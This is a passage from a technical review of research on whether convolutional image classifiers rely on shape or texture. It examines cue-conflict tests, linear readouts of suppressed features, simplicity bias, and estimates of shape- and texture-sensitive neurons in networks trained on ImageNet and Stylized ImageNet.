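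They found that networks can use fairly long-range spatial relations, but only up to an intermediate scale, and that the extent depends heavily on the images. Adding the second network to one with small patches helped a lot on hand-drawn sketches, which have no texture, but only a little on ImageNet and on photographs of animals. The networks also used different strategies for different ImageNet classes. The average accuracy of a shape readout could similarly combine some categories that need only a distinctive fragment with others that depend on how the parts are arranged. Measuring accuracy for each category on images with rearranged parts would help to separate these two groups.

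### Do the networks already classify by local shape?

If the decodable shape consists mostly of local contours, the contrast between a network that contains shape information and one that classifies by texture becomes less clear. Burgert and colleagues argue that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and aren't biased towards texture. Cue-conflict images show which of two conflicting cues determines a network's classification. To estimate how much a network depends on each cue in ordinary photographs, Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured the loss of accuracy.

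They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, and to disrupt local shape they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces and mostly preserves edges, and removed color by converting the images to grayscale. Twenty people took the same test. Each figure below is the share of its original accuracy that a person or network kept:

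| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Grayscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training is the most similar to the networks in the readout experiments. It performed fairly well when the pieces were about 75 pixels wide and badly when they were about 37. Smoothing the texture reduced its accuracy by about a fifth. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends on contours and parts that fit within a fairly small area.

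If so, a decoded shape label would reflect information the network already uses to classify photographs. The low shape match on cue-conflict images would then come largely from style transfer spreading texture into the background.

The size of the drop from 83% to 28% is hard to interpret, however, because the finer grid not only breaks up parts but also adds many more false edges, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. BagNets can classify images from much smaller patches, so a shuffled image still contains a lot of usable evidence. A standard ResNet-50 may fail partly because of the false edges.

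*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* raises a more general objection. Shuffling and smoothing may destroy different amounts of information about the category, in which case a larger loss of accuracy doesn't show greater reliance. The paper proposes a common scale. It describes every image with a fixed set of hand-designed features and compares how far apart the categories are, $S_B$, with how spread out the images are within each category, $S_W$:

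$$J = \frac{S_B}{S_W} \qquad\qquad \text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

The semantic degradation index (SDI) is the fraction by which altering the images reduces $J$, so a drop from 2.0 to 1.2 gives an SDI of 0.4. The researchers compared blurring, which reduces texture, with a distortion that bends the image like a rubber sheet, at settings with similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under the distortion. The researchers take this as evidence that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

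This reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues, but the new scale may not be the main reason. The paper also replaced shuffling with bending, and the edge-preserving filter with an ordinary blur. At one pair of settings chosen without matching the SDI, ResNet-50 already kept 72.3% of its accuracy under bending and 64.1% under blur, and three of the other four networks also kept more under bending. Bending an image leaves many small parts recognisable, while blurring removes fine contours as well as texture, so a network that depended on local contours might well lose more accuracy under blur. In both sets of results, the readout could be getting the shape label from local contours. The results differ mainly in how much they suggest the network's own classifier uses those contours.

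Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that the cue-conflict method puts texture in the background and that the suppression method never fully removes either cue. Kayyam's accompanying paper, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, argues that apparent evidence for shape bias usually reflects reliance on local fragments. By this standard, a readout that decodes "cat" from the ears hasn't recovered shape in the sense that matters for human vision.

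Kayyam tested the idea on small artificial images in which every square had stripes and every circle had dots, so either cue was enough to learn the task. When the patterns were swapped, the networks classified the images by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Kayyam attributes this to convolution, whose filters respond to small areas, and to pooling, which discards spatial relations. But a multilayer perceptron, which has no built-in preference for nearby pixels, also did better with texture alone. The experiment therefore supports the explanation that networks learn the easier cue more than the explanation that convolution causes the bias.

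Hermann and colleagues also found evidence against a strict architectural limit. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on Navon figures, which are large letters built from small copies of another letter, so that only the arrangement of the copies identifies the large letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Convolutional networks can evidently learn an arrangement when the labels require it. ImageNet labels may seldom require this, which would explain why the shape information in an ImageNet classifier seems to consist mostly of fragments.

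## How the training task raises or lowers the decodability of shape

If a network learns the arrangement of parts only when it needs that information to predict the labels, changing the labels should change what a readout can recover. ImageNet is poorly suited to testing this because researchers can't control how well shape and texture each predict its categories. Hermann and Lampinen instead trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on artificial images, where they could choose which features predicted the label and how reliably.

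### Shape, texture and color varied independently

The first set of images consists of Navon figures, in which small letters make up a large one. The large letter counts as the shape and the small letters as the texture. Each of the 650 pairs of different letters appears at five positions, with the large and small letters rotated separately by up to 45 degrees. Each image in the second set, Trifeature, shows a single object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colors. The object's position and angle vary, and a patch of 10 by 10 pixels is enough to identify its texture.

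In each task, the network learned to name one target feature while the others varied independently of it. The researchers left three values of each non-target feature out of training, so a network trained to name shapes had to recognize a triangle in textures or colors it had never seen. The letters had 23 categories and Trifeature had seven, so chance accuracy was 4.3% and 14.3%, respectively.

They then froze the network and fitted a linear readout for every feature, including those the network had no reason to learn. In the images for the readouts, the features were uncorrelated, so a shape readout could not succeed by detecting texture. They fitted the same readouts to an untrained network and compared the two accuracies for each feature $f$:

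$$\Delta_f = \text{accuracy}_f(\text{trained}) - \text{accuracy}_f(\text{untrained})$$

Hermann and Lampinen call a feature enhanced when this difference is positive and suppressed when it is negative. A suppressed feature can still be decoded with accuracy far above chance.

### What a readout finds before training

Readouts from pool3 of an untrained AlexNet identified both the large and the small letters more than 60% of the time. Readouts from the pre-pool layer of an untrained ResNet-50 were about 25% accurate, still well above chance. On Trifeature, color was the easiest feature to decode from both untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture. Color readouts were already perfect at AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

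The ImageNet readout experiments did not include an untrained baseline. AlexNet's 77.9% accuracy for shape on cue-conflict images may therefore be due largely to its architecture and only slightly to what it learned from photographs. The untrained results on Navon figures can't simply be subtracted from that accuracy, because Navon figures differ too much from cue-conflict images. ResNet-50's untrained layers preserved much less shape information, so training probably explains more of its 66.2% accuracy.

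Accuracy also fell from each fully connected layer to the next in the untrained AlexNet, so the similar fall in the ImageNet-trained AlexNet needn't come from learning to prefer texture. However, Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed fc6 and fc7 from 4,096 units to 95 for the letters and 29 for Trifeature, which forces these layers to discard far more information than the standard ones.

### Training on one feature

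Training made the target feature, the one a network learned to classify, easier to decode in both architectures, except where decoding was already perfect. The target was highly decodable from every layer tested. Training also made the other features harder to decode, though they stayed above chance. Shape became less decodable in networks trained on texture or color, and texture became less decodable in networks trained on shape. In AlexNet, the non-target features were easiest to decode from pool3 and harder to decode from each later layer.

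Shape can therefore still be decoded from a network trained on a task in which shape was useless, because some of the shape information present before training survives. The distances between a network's representations of different images also reflect its initial state. Hermann and Lampinen found that, by this measure, a network trained on one feature resembled an untrained network more than it resembled a network trained on another feature.

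### When two features predict the label equally well

Natural categories usually have both a typical shape and a typical texture. To imitate this, Hermann and Lampinen paired the values of two features in the Trifeature dataset, so that every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange. A model could then learn the task from either feature alone.

When color and shape both predicted the label, color was much more decodable than shape, and when shape and texture both did, shape was more decodable than texture. The order was the same in the untrained networks. The less decodable feature sometimes fell below its decodability before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. In AlexNet, this happened to shape at pool3 and fc6 when it was paired with color, and to texture at pool3 when it was paired with shape. In ResNet-50, it happened to shape after pooling when it was paired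 with color.

A further experiment made one feature perfectly predictive and varied how often a second one accompanied it. At a 50% match, for example, half of the triangles were red and the rest had other colors. Training suppressed the decodability of the second feature by a roughly constant amount until the match reached 90%, where it slightly enhanced it. Over most of the range, a partly predictive feature was suppressed about as much as an irrelevant one.

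It is puzzling that shape was more decodable than texture on Trifeature, because networks trained on ImageNet classify mostly by texture. For AlexNet, part of the conflict arises because Hermann and Lampinen measured which feature they could decode, rather than which one the network used to classify. By their measure, shape was also more decodable in the convolutional layers of the ImageNet-trained AlexNet. ResNet-50 is harder to explain, because texture was more decodable after training on ImageNet, while shape was more decodable after training on Trifeature.

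Differences between the images probably explain much of this. A Trifeature triangle keeps the same outline wherever it appears, but cats in photographs take many poses and are often partly hidden. How much of the image the texture covers also matters. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tartaglini and colleagues faded the background texture in conflict images and found that networks classified the images by shape more often as the texture faded.

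The rule that training favors the initially more decodable feature could still hold on ImageNet if texture is easier to decode than shape from natural photographs. Testing this would require decoding shape and texture from an untrained ResNet-50's responses to such photographs.

### An easy feature against a more reliable one

Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network would rely on an easier feature over a more reliable one. They used lists of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. The first sixteen values contained an easy feature, which a linear classifier can extract, and the other sixteen contained a hard one, the XOR of two inputs. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied the easy feature's match rate from 50% to 100%. They trained a five-layer perceptron on 256 examples, then measured its reliance on each feature by testing it on inputs where the other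 feature did not predict the label.

When the easy feature was 80% reliable and the hard one 90%, the network preferred the easy one. If the two features err independently, an ideal classifier would weight each by the log-odds of its reliability $p$, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.4 for the easy feature and 2.2 for the hard one. It would therefore follow the hard feature whenever they disagreed and be right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the easy feature alone.

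The hard feature was reliably decodable from the last hidden layer only when the network used it. A nonlinear readout with 64 hidden units and 2,048 training examples did little better than a linear one, so nonlinear encoding does not explain why the linear readout did poorly when the network ignored the feature. In the cat and elephant example, however, a readout could still recover the ignored feature.

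Readouts could still recover single input values from the network with about 80% accuracy, even those in the half of the list whose feature was useless. But computing XOR requires two values. If a readout gets each value right 80% of the time, with independent errors, the XOR of two values will be right only $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%, of the time.

The course of training suggests why the easy feature has an advantage. In runs where the easy feature was only 65% reliable, readouts could already decode it with about 75% accuracy before training, while the hard feature was at chance. The network learned the easy feature first. As it learned the hard one, it used the easy feature less and that feature became less decodable, though neither measure fell to chance.

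### The Dominoes experiments

Kirichenko and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about ignored features using Dominoes images, which place one picture above another. The top half is a handwritten 0 or 1, which a linear classifier can tell apart. The bottom half is harder to classify and always determines the label. It shows a 7 or a 9 in one version, a coat or a dress in the second, and a car or a truck in the third. They trained a ResNet-20 from scratch on images where the top half agreed with the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time.

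Each network's score was its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of top and bottom. With 100% agreement, the networks relied entirely on the easy digit, and this worst-group accuracy was 0%. Yet a linear readout of the last convolutional features, fitted on balanced combinations, separated 7s from 9s with 99% worst-group accuracy and also did well on clothing. With 95% or 99% agreement, readouts of all three versions came close to the accuracy of networks trained on the bottom half alone.

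High decoded accuracy doesn't prove that a network learned the ignored feature, since features for other shapes may serve nearly as well. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training networks only on the top digit and then fitting readouts for the bottom half. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and these readouts reached 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. With 100% agreement, networks trained on both halves clearly beat this baseline only for digits and were comparable to it for clothing and vehicles. With 95% or 99% agreement, they beat it on all three.

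A related test on colored digits shows a gradual decline. The network had to sort handwritten digits into five classes while each class tended to have its own color. Retraining the last layer on images with random colors gave these worst-group accuracies:

| Color agrees with class | Original network | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
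| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained without the correlation scored 94.5%. So even when the original network failed completely on its worst group, a new last layer could recover much of the digit's shape. But the scores in the last column fall by 16.5 points as color becomes more reliable, which suggests this easy feature reduced what the network learned about shape.

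This makes the disagreement with Hermann and Lampinen smaller than it looks. They count a feature as suppressed when it is less decodable than in an untrained network, while Kirichenko and colleagues mainly ask how close its decoding accuracy comes to the best a trained network can reach. If a readout from an untrained network had scored 85% on the colored digits, a score of 77.3% after training would be suppression by the first standard and a good recovery by the second. Kirichenko and colleagues regard their results as adding to the earlier ones, and accept that some datasets make networks suppress useful features.

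### Why a few exceptions make a difference

The Dominoes readouts succeeded when either some training images broke the link between the easy feature and the label, or the ignored feature was not too much harder than the easy one. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, explain why such exceptions help. Suppose the hard feature always gives the correct label and the easy feature agrees with that label in a fraction $\lambda$ of the training examples. A network that has learned only the easy feature does best by giving its predicted label a probability of $\lambda$.

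With cross-entropy loss, the push that an example gives to the weights is proportional to the probability the network assigns to the wrong label. For a share $\lambda$ of the examples, that probability is $1-\lambda$. For the remaining $1-\lambda$, it is $\lambda$. The average is $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, compared with one half for a network that has learned nothing. Learning the easy feature therefore multiplies the gradient for the hard one by

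$$\frac{2\lambda(1-\lambda)}{1/2} = 4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

This factor is 0.36 when the features agree 90% of the time, 0.19 at 95%, about 0.04 at 99% and zero at 100%. In practice, the network's predictions never become completely certain, and it may learn something about the hard feature before it has fully learned the easy one. But a few examples where the features disagree are enough to turn a vanishing gradient into a small one.

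In experiments with artificial binary features and unlimited new examples, Qiu and colleagues found that networks eventually learned the hard feature perfectly, even at 99% agreement. Learning it took longer when the easy feature was simpler, and with limited data this delay led to worse final performance. The networks also kept the easy feature, mostly in separate units, so a new last layer could shift weight from the easy feature to the hard one.

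Hermann and Lampinen's binary experiment was much less favorable to the hard feature, because it had only 256 training examples and the hard feature was wrong 10% of the time. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation of why the amount of data matters. It treats learning as a search for the shortest message that describes both a rule and the labels the rule fails to predict. A complex rule takes more bits to describe, so it shortens the message only when there are enough examples for it to save bits on.

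Their account gives a rough estimate for the binary experiment. Describing each label takes about 0.72 bits given a feature that is right 80% of the time, and about 0.47 bits given one that is right 90% of the time. Over 256 examples, the more reliable XOR feature saves about 65 bits. If the XOR rule takes more than 65 extra bits to describe, the easy rule gives the shorter message. With ten times as many examples, the saving would be ten times as large. Networks don't literally minimise message length, but Marty and colleagues found that, on a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

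The hardest Dominoes case, in which both halves of the image perfectly predict the label, is still hard. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained a four-layer perceptron on such images, with digits paired with cars and trucks. Swapping the digit reversed nearly all the network's answers, while swapping the vehicle had almost no effect. Yunis then retrained the network repeatedly, each time blocking the strongest directions in its earlier weight matrices. Later networks relied heavily on the vehicles, and swapping these produced error rates above 70%.

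Decodability changed much less than behavior. A linear readout separated cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy in networks from early rounds and 69.3% in networks from later rounds. The gain is uncertain because the later figure had a reported spread of 3.9 points. Yunis adds that both scores are probably inflated, because the readout had almost as much capacity as the original network.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can also affect which features a network learns. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, which rescales the update for each weight separately. The vehicle feature in Dominoes was more decodable after training with Adam than with stochastic gradient descent. But Adam doesn't prevent suppression, because Hermann and Lampinen's Trifeature networks were trained with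 it and still showed suppression.

Results for Muon, a newer optimizer that gives weaker directions relatively larger updates, are mixed. It did not make Yunis's network use the vehicles. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that, on digits with an added pixel that hinted at the label, gradient descent generalised better when the pixel was faint and Muon when it was bright, so a preference for the dominant feature helps when that feature is the right one.

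### Learning order and the strength of a feature

In all these experiments, networks learned to predict a single label from competing features. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed this competition by training networks to predict each feature with a separate output. In one experiment, the easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network predicted both perfectly on new examples.

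The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. This reverses the direction of a readout by predicting the activations $h$ from the feature:

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h}(f)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat{h}(f)$ is the best linear prediction of the activations from the feature, and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. In the earlier example with activations $s$ and $3t$, texture explains 90% of the variance and shape 10% when the two vary independently, even though a linear readout recovers both perfectly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar imbalance in the trained network, where the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature around 5%.

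Learning order explains part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a nonlinear feature such as XOR through different intermediate steps, each of which leaves a different pattern in the activations. When they trained the hard feature first and counted all patterns related to its inputs, the gap disappeared.

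Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on mixed images, but 94% when the birds appeared on plain grey. Pretraining on ImageNet probably supplied the bird features, which may help to explain this result.

The strength of a feature also affects later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the frozen activations, using a new label that both features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied more on the easy feature, as in the $s + 9t$ example, and this preference grew as the two features became more reliable.

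For images, the feature that networks represented most strongly wasn't always the easiest to learn. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to name the color, texture and shape of a single object. Plain convolutional networks represented color most strongly at the final pooling layer, but ResNets represented shape most strongly, even though they learned it last. When the images contained three objects, and the networks had to name the properties of one and compare the other two, both kinds of network represented color and texture more strongly than shape. Follow-up experiments suggested that the extra objects and the smaller number of categories both contributed to this change. Photographs often contain several objects, which may be another reason why shape is more decodable on Trifeature than on ImageNet.

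## What training on stylized images changes inside the network

Training on Stylized ImageNet raises ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, but shape bias is measured only from the network's answers. To look for a corresponding change in the inner layers, Islam and colleagues estimated how strongly each layer responds to shape and to texture, and fitted segmentation readouts to the same networks.

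### Estimating the share of neurons that respond to shape

Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) introduced the estimate in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* to decide how many dimensions to give each concept when they rearranged a network's activations into interpretable parts. It uses pairs of images that share one property. To make these pairs, Islam and colleagues took PASCAL VOC photographs of single objects and repainted each one in the same five textures. A shape pair is one photograph in two textures, and a texture pair is two photographs from different categories in the same texture.

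A neuron here means one entry in a layer's list of activations. For each neuron $i$, the researchers collect its activations $z_i^a$ and $z_i^b$ for the two images in every pair and calculate the correlation $\rho_i$ between them. A neuron that responds only to texture has nearly the same activation for both images in a texture pair, so its correlation across those pairs is close to 1. The correlation also sets a lower limit on the mutual information between the two activations:

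$$\text{MI}(z_i^a, z_i^b) \ge -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 - \rho_i^2)$$

This assumes that the neuron's activations follow a normal distribution. A correlation of 0.6 then guarantees at least 0.32 bits, and a correlation of 0.9 guarantees at least 1.2 bits.

The bound justifies using correlations, but the method doesn't add up the bits. It combines the correlations of all the neurons into a shape score and a texture score, $s_{\text{shape}}$ and $s_{\text{texture}}$. A softmax turns these into shares of the layer, with a third, "residual" share for everything else:

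$$\text{share}_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_{\text{shape}}} + e^{s_{\text{texture}}} + e^{s_{\text{residual}}}}$$

Islam and colleagues describe each score as a sum of correlations and set the residual score to the number of neurons. With 2,048 neurons, that would give the residual almost 100% of the layer. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) describes a version that averages the correlations and sets the residual score to 1. The published shares in both papers fit the averaged version.

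Multiplying a layer's shape share by its size gives a number of "shape neurons". For the last stage of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, 17.0% of 2,048 neurons gives 349, but this calculation doesn't identify individual neurons. A layer in which every neuron responded equally to shape and texture would get the same shares as a layer split evenly between specialised shape neurons and specialised texture neurons.

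Individual neurons may carry both content and style. Saha and colleagues sorted the neurons of a Swin transformer into a content group and a style group. An image's nearest neighbors in the style group were only 1.1 times as likely to share its style as its nearest neighbors in the content group. When they instead separated content from style with a general linear transformation of the activations, the ratio was 16. In ResNets, however, neighbors rarely shared a style whichever method the researchers used.

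The scale of the shares is also misleading. Shape and texture would each get $1/(1 + 1 + e)$, or 21%, even if both had an average correlation of zero. A higher texture score can push the shape share below that. The choice of images lowers it further, because the two images in a shape pair never have the same texture. With five textures, a neuron that responds only to texture has a correlation of −0.25 across shape pairs. A layer of only such neurons would have a shape share of 12.5% and a texture share of 43.7%.

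### Where the shares change

Islam and colleagues report these shares for three ResNet-50s:

| Stage | ImageNet: shape | ImageNet: texture | Stylized ImageNet: shape | Stylized ImageNet: texture | Both, then ImageNet: shape | Both, then ImageNet: texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 12.5% | 42.2% | 12.5% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 14.1% | 40.6% | 14.1% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 14.8% | 39.5% | 14.8% | 39.5% |
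| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 17.7% | 34.7% | 17.7% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 26.2% | 23.3% | 18.4% | 31.2% |

The first three stages are almost identical in all three networks. Training on stylized images has a small effect on the fourth stage and a much larger one on the fifth.

Islam and colleagues interpret the first row as showing that about 12.5% of first-stage neurons encode shape, but the same share would be expected from a layer that responds only to texture. The stage still passes on contours, but changing an object's texture apparently alters the stage's responses so much that they correlate only weakly with the responses to the original.

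The change in the fifth stage is larger than the shares make it look. If the shares come from averaged correlations, the average for shape rises from −0.06 with ImageNet training to 0.34 with Stylized ImageNet training, and the average for texture falls from 0.62 to 0.23. The ImageNet network's strong response to texture lowers its shape correlation by roughly 0.16, so the negative value doesn't mean that the network ignores shape.

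Some of this change may be specific to repainted images. A high shape correlation means that a neuron responds similarly to the same object in different textures, which is useful for classifying Stylized ImageNet. Islam and colleagues also made their test images with the style-transfer method used to create that training set, though with different textures.

The third network trained on both image sets and then on ImageNet alone. Its fourth stage has a shape share that matches the stylized network's, but its fifth stage has a share of 18.4%, close to the ImageNet network's. The paper gives no shares for this network before the last phase of training, so it is unclear whether that phase undid most of an earlier increase or mixed training never raised the fifth stage's share as far as training on stylized images alone did.

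Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* that networks can switch quickly from classifying by object to classifying by texture. They added textures to CIFAR-10 photographs and first trained two small convolutional networks on images where the texture matched the object's class only as often as chance. On images where object and texture conflicted, the networks named the object 30.5% of the time and the texture's class 6.8% of the time. After one more epoch of training on images where texture was highly predictive of class, the figures were 4.7% and 82.7%. These figures measure the networks' answers, so they don't show how much the inner layers changed.

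Other architectures change in much the same way, although two rows in Islam and colleagues' comparison seem to contain copying errors. The ImageNet row for ResNet-50 lists 14.1% for shape and 40.2% for texture, which are the figures for its second stage. The row for VGG-16 lists 15.3% and 37.9%, which match ResNet-50's fourth stage. The neuron counts given for VGG-16 in the text, 710 and 1,321 out of 4,096, imply 17.3% and 32.3%. With these corrections, the last layers before the scores compare as follows:

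| Network | Shape, ImageNet | Shape, Stylized ImageNet | Texture, ImageNet | Texture, Stylized ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.0% | 26.2% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| AlexNet | 18.0% | 26.0% | 30.6% | 21.5% |
| VGG-16 | 17.3% | 26.6% | 32.3% | 21.5% |

In AlexNet, the two kinds of training produce similar shares up to the second pooling layer and diverge from the third convolutional layer onwards. After ImageNet training, the shape share rises from 17.0% in the first layer to 21.7% at pool3, then falls to 18.8% at fc6 and 18.0% at fc7. Hermann and colleagues, using linear readouts, also found shape harder to decode in the fully connected layers. After training on Stylized ImageNet, the shape share is 25.4% at pool3, 24.5% at fc6 and 26.0% at fc7. The decline almost disappears, so the fully connected layers evidently don't have to weaken the response to shape.

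In the convolutional layers of the ImageNet-trained AlexNet, texture becomes easier to decode with depth, even though its share falls from 35.0% to 23.8%. The two measures can differ because the share, like distances between images, counts every neuron equally, while a readout can rely on a few informative ones.

Islam and colleagues also followed ResNet-50 through 90 epochs of training. In the last stage, the texture share started high and fell, while the shape share rose. Both changes were faster and larger on Stylized ImageNet than on ordinary ImageNet. By this measure, training on ordinary ImageNet makes texture less dominant in the last stage than it was with random weights, although the trained network still classifies mostly by texture.

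Oliveira and colleagues found a similar trade-off across 624 ImageNet-trained networks. On average, a network with a shape share one point higher had a texture share about one point lower (correlation −0.91). They interpret this as competition, in which more accurate networks discard texture information in favor of shape. But part of the trade-off comes from the softmax, because raising one score lowers the other's share. A lower texture share also doesn't show that texture has become less decodable. The shares do relate somewhat to behavior, since shape share divided by the sum of both shares had a correlation of 0.66 with shape bias.

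A network can also become shape-biased without losing its texture detectors. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) studied adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. This training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22.2% to 70.4%. Yet neurons in the adversarially trained networks often switched from detecting objects to detecting textures and colors. Chen and colleagues also found that texture-detecting neurons could be very useful for classifying images by shape.

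Islam and colleagues checked their estimates of the number of texture neurons with Network Dissection, which compares the image regions where a neuron is most active with regions that people have labelled. It has no labels for shape, so they could not use it to check their shape estimates. Network Dissection found 499 texture neurons in ResNet-50, compared with their estimate of 692. The two methods broadly agreed on which networks had more texture neurons, except for BagNet-9.

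### Segmentation readouts from the same networks

A larger shape share doesn't necessarily make an object's outline easier to recover. Islam and colleagues tested this with their segmentation readouts, which they fitted on ordinary PASCAL VOC photographs and also tested on repainted ones. The scores are mIoU:

| ResNet-50 trained on | Mask, ordinary | Category, ordinary | Mask, repainted | Category, repainted |
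|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.8 | 61.6 | 45.7 | 8.5 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 76.4 | 53.7 | 60.3 | 26.4 |
| Both, then ImageNet | 77.8 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 9.0 |

On ordinary photographs, the stylized network scores 3.4 points lower on masks and 7.9 points lower on categories. Texture helps a readout find objects and tell them apart, and the stylized network responds less strongly to texture, so its scores could be lower even if it contains just as much shape information.

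The order reverses on repainted photographs, where the ImageNet network's category score falls from 61.6 to 8.5 and the stylized network keeps about half of its score. Islam and colleagues conclude that these networks capture an object's shape but can't assign its pixels to the right category. Another possibility is that the networks encode the category but the readout can't use that information. Texture helps to predict the category in ordinary photographs, so a readout fitted on them will probably learn to rely on it.

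Park and colleagues measured how much a readout's accuracy depends on the images used to fit it. They fitted linear readouts to CIFAR-10 photographs with added textures, using raw pixels and the activations of six frozen networks. When texture matched the class only by chance in the fitting images, the readouts were right on 56.9% of conflict images across these seven sets of inputs. When texture always matched the class, they were right on 11.4% and chose the texture's class on 85.5%. Removing the added texture from the test images narrowed this gap but didn't close it, with scores of 65.9% and 35.6%. The networks were the same in both conditions, so a low score can come entirely from the images used to fit the readout.

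The ImageNet network's score of 8.5 is therefore weak evidence that category information is missing. Readouts fitted on cue-conflict images recovered shape categories from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, although that task was easier. Fitting the segmentation readouts on repainted photographs would show how much of the gap between the two networks remains.

The stylized network's advantage could have a similar cause. The network was trained to give an object the same label when its texture changed, so its activations probably vary less with texture. A readout fitted on ordinary photographs would then keep working when the texture changes, even if both networks contained the same amount of shape information.

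Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) found in *From photos to sketches* that a network can contain useful information about unfamiliar images without using it. An ImageNet-trained VGG-16 correctly named 79% of objects in photographs but only 14% in line drawings. Its early and intermediate layers represented the similarities between objects in much the same way for both, but its late layers did not. After the researchers retrained only the last block of convolutions and the fully connected layers on about 51,000 drawings, the network recognised drawings as well as photographs, so the frozen earlier layers must already have provided enough information. The experiment doesn't show whether the original network's final convolutional features also contained enough information, because the retraining changed them.

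Islam and colleagues highlight a repainted image of a bird that the network trained on stylized images classified correctly. A readout with one convolutional layer recovered only part of the bird's outline and labelled only part of it "bird". They take this as evidence that shape-biased networks don't classify by an object's entire shape. The network may have needed only a few distinctive contours to classify the bird, but a more flexible readout might also have recovered more of the outline.

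The network that finished its training on ImageNet does no better than the ordinary network on repainted photographs, and slightly worse on unaltered ones. Kirichenko and colleagues suggested that this network has better shape features but a last layer that favors texture. Its slightly higher shape share fits that idea, but the segmentation scores don't support it.

### Keeping and removing neurons

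To find out which neurons the readouts depend on, Islam and colleagues ranked the neurons separately for shape and for texture, so a neuron can rank highly on both lists. New readouts from the ImageNet network worked better with only its top texture neurons than with only its top shape neurons, while the reverse was true for the stylized network. This is good evidence that the most useful features for segmentation differ between the two networks.

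A second test removed the top neurons without refitting the readout. With 300 neurons removed, the scores on ordinary photographs were:

| Network and task | None removed | Shape neurons removed | Texture neurons removed | Residual neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, mask | 70.6 | 61.6 | 66.3 | 62.9 |
| ImageNet, category | 50.9 | 38.0 | 37.6 | 40.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet, mask | 76.4 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 62.3 |
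| Stylized ImageNet, category | 53.7 | 25.8 | 27.9 | 30.1 |

Islam and colleagues conclude that the stylized network depends more on its shape neurons, because removing shape neurons lowers its scores more than the ImageNet network's. But the two networks seem to have had different readouts. In the first column, the ImageNet network's scores of 70.6 and 50.9 match the one-layer readout reported elsewhere in the paper, while the stylized network's 76.4 and 53.7 match the three-layer one. Since the deeper readout may be more sensitive to missing inputs, the sizes of the drops aren't comparable.

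The drops after removing only 100 neurons support the same conclusion. The stylized network's mask score fell by 11 to 12 points whether the researchers removed shape, texture or residual neurons, while the ImageNet network's score fell by about 1 to 2 points in each case. The stylized network with its readout was more fragile in general, not only when it lost shape neurons.

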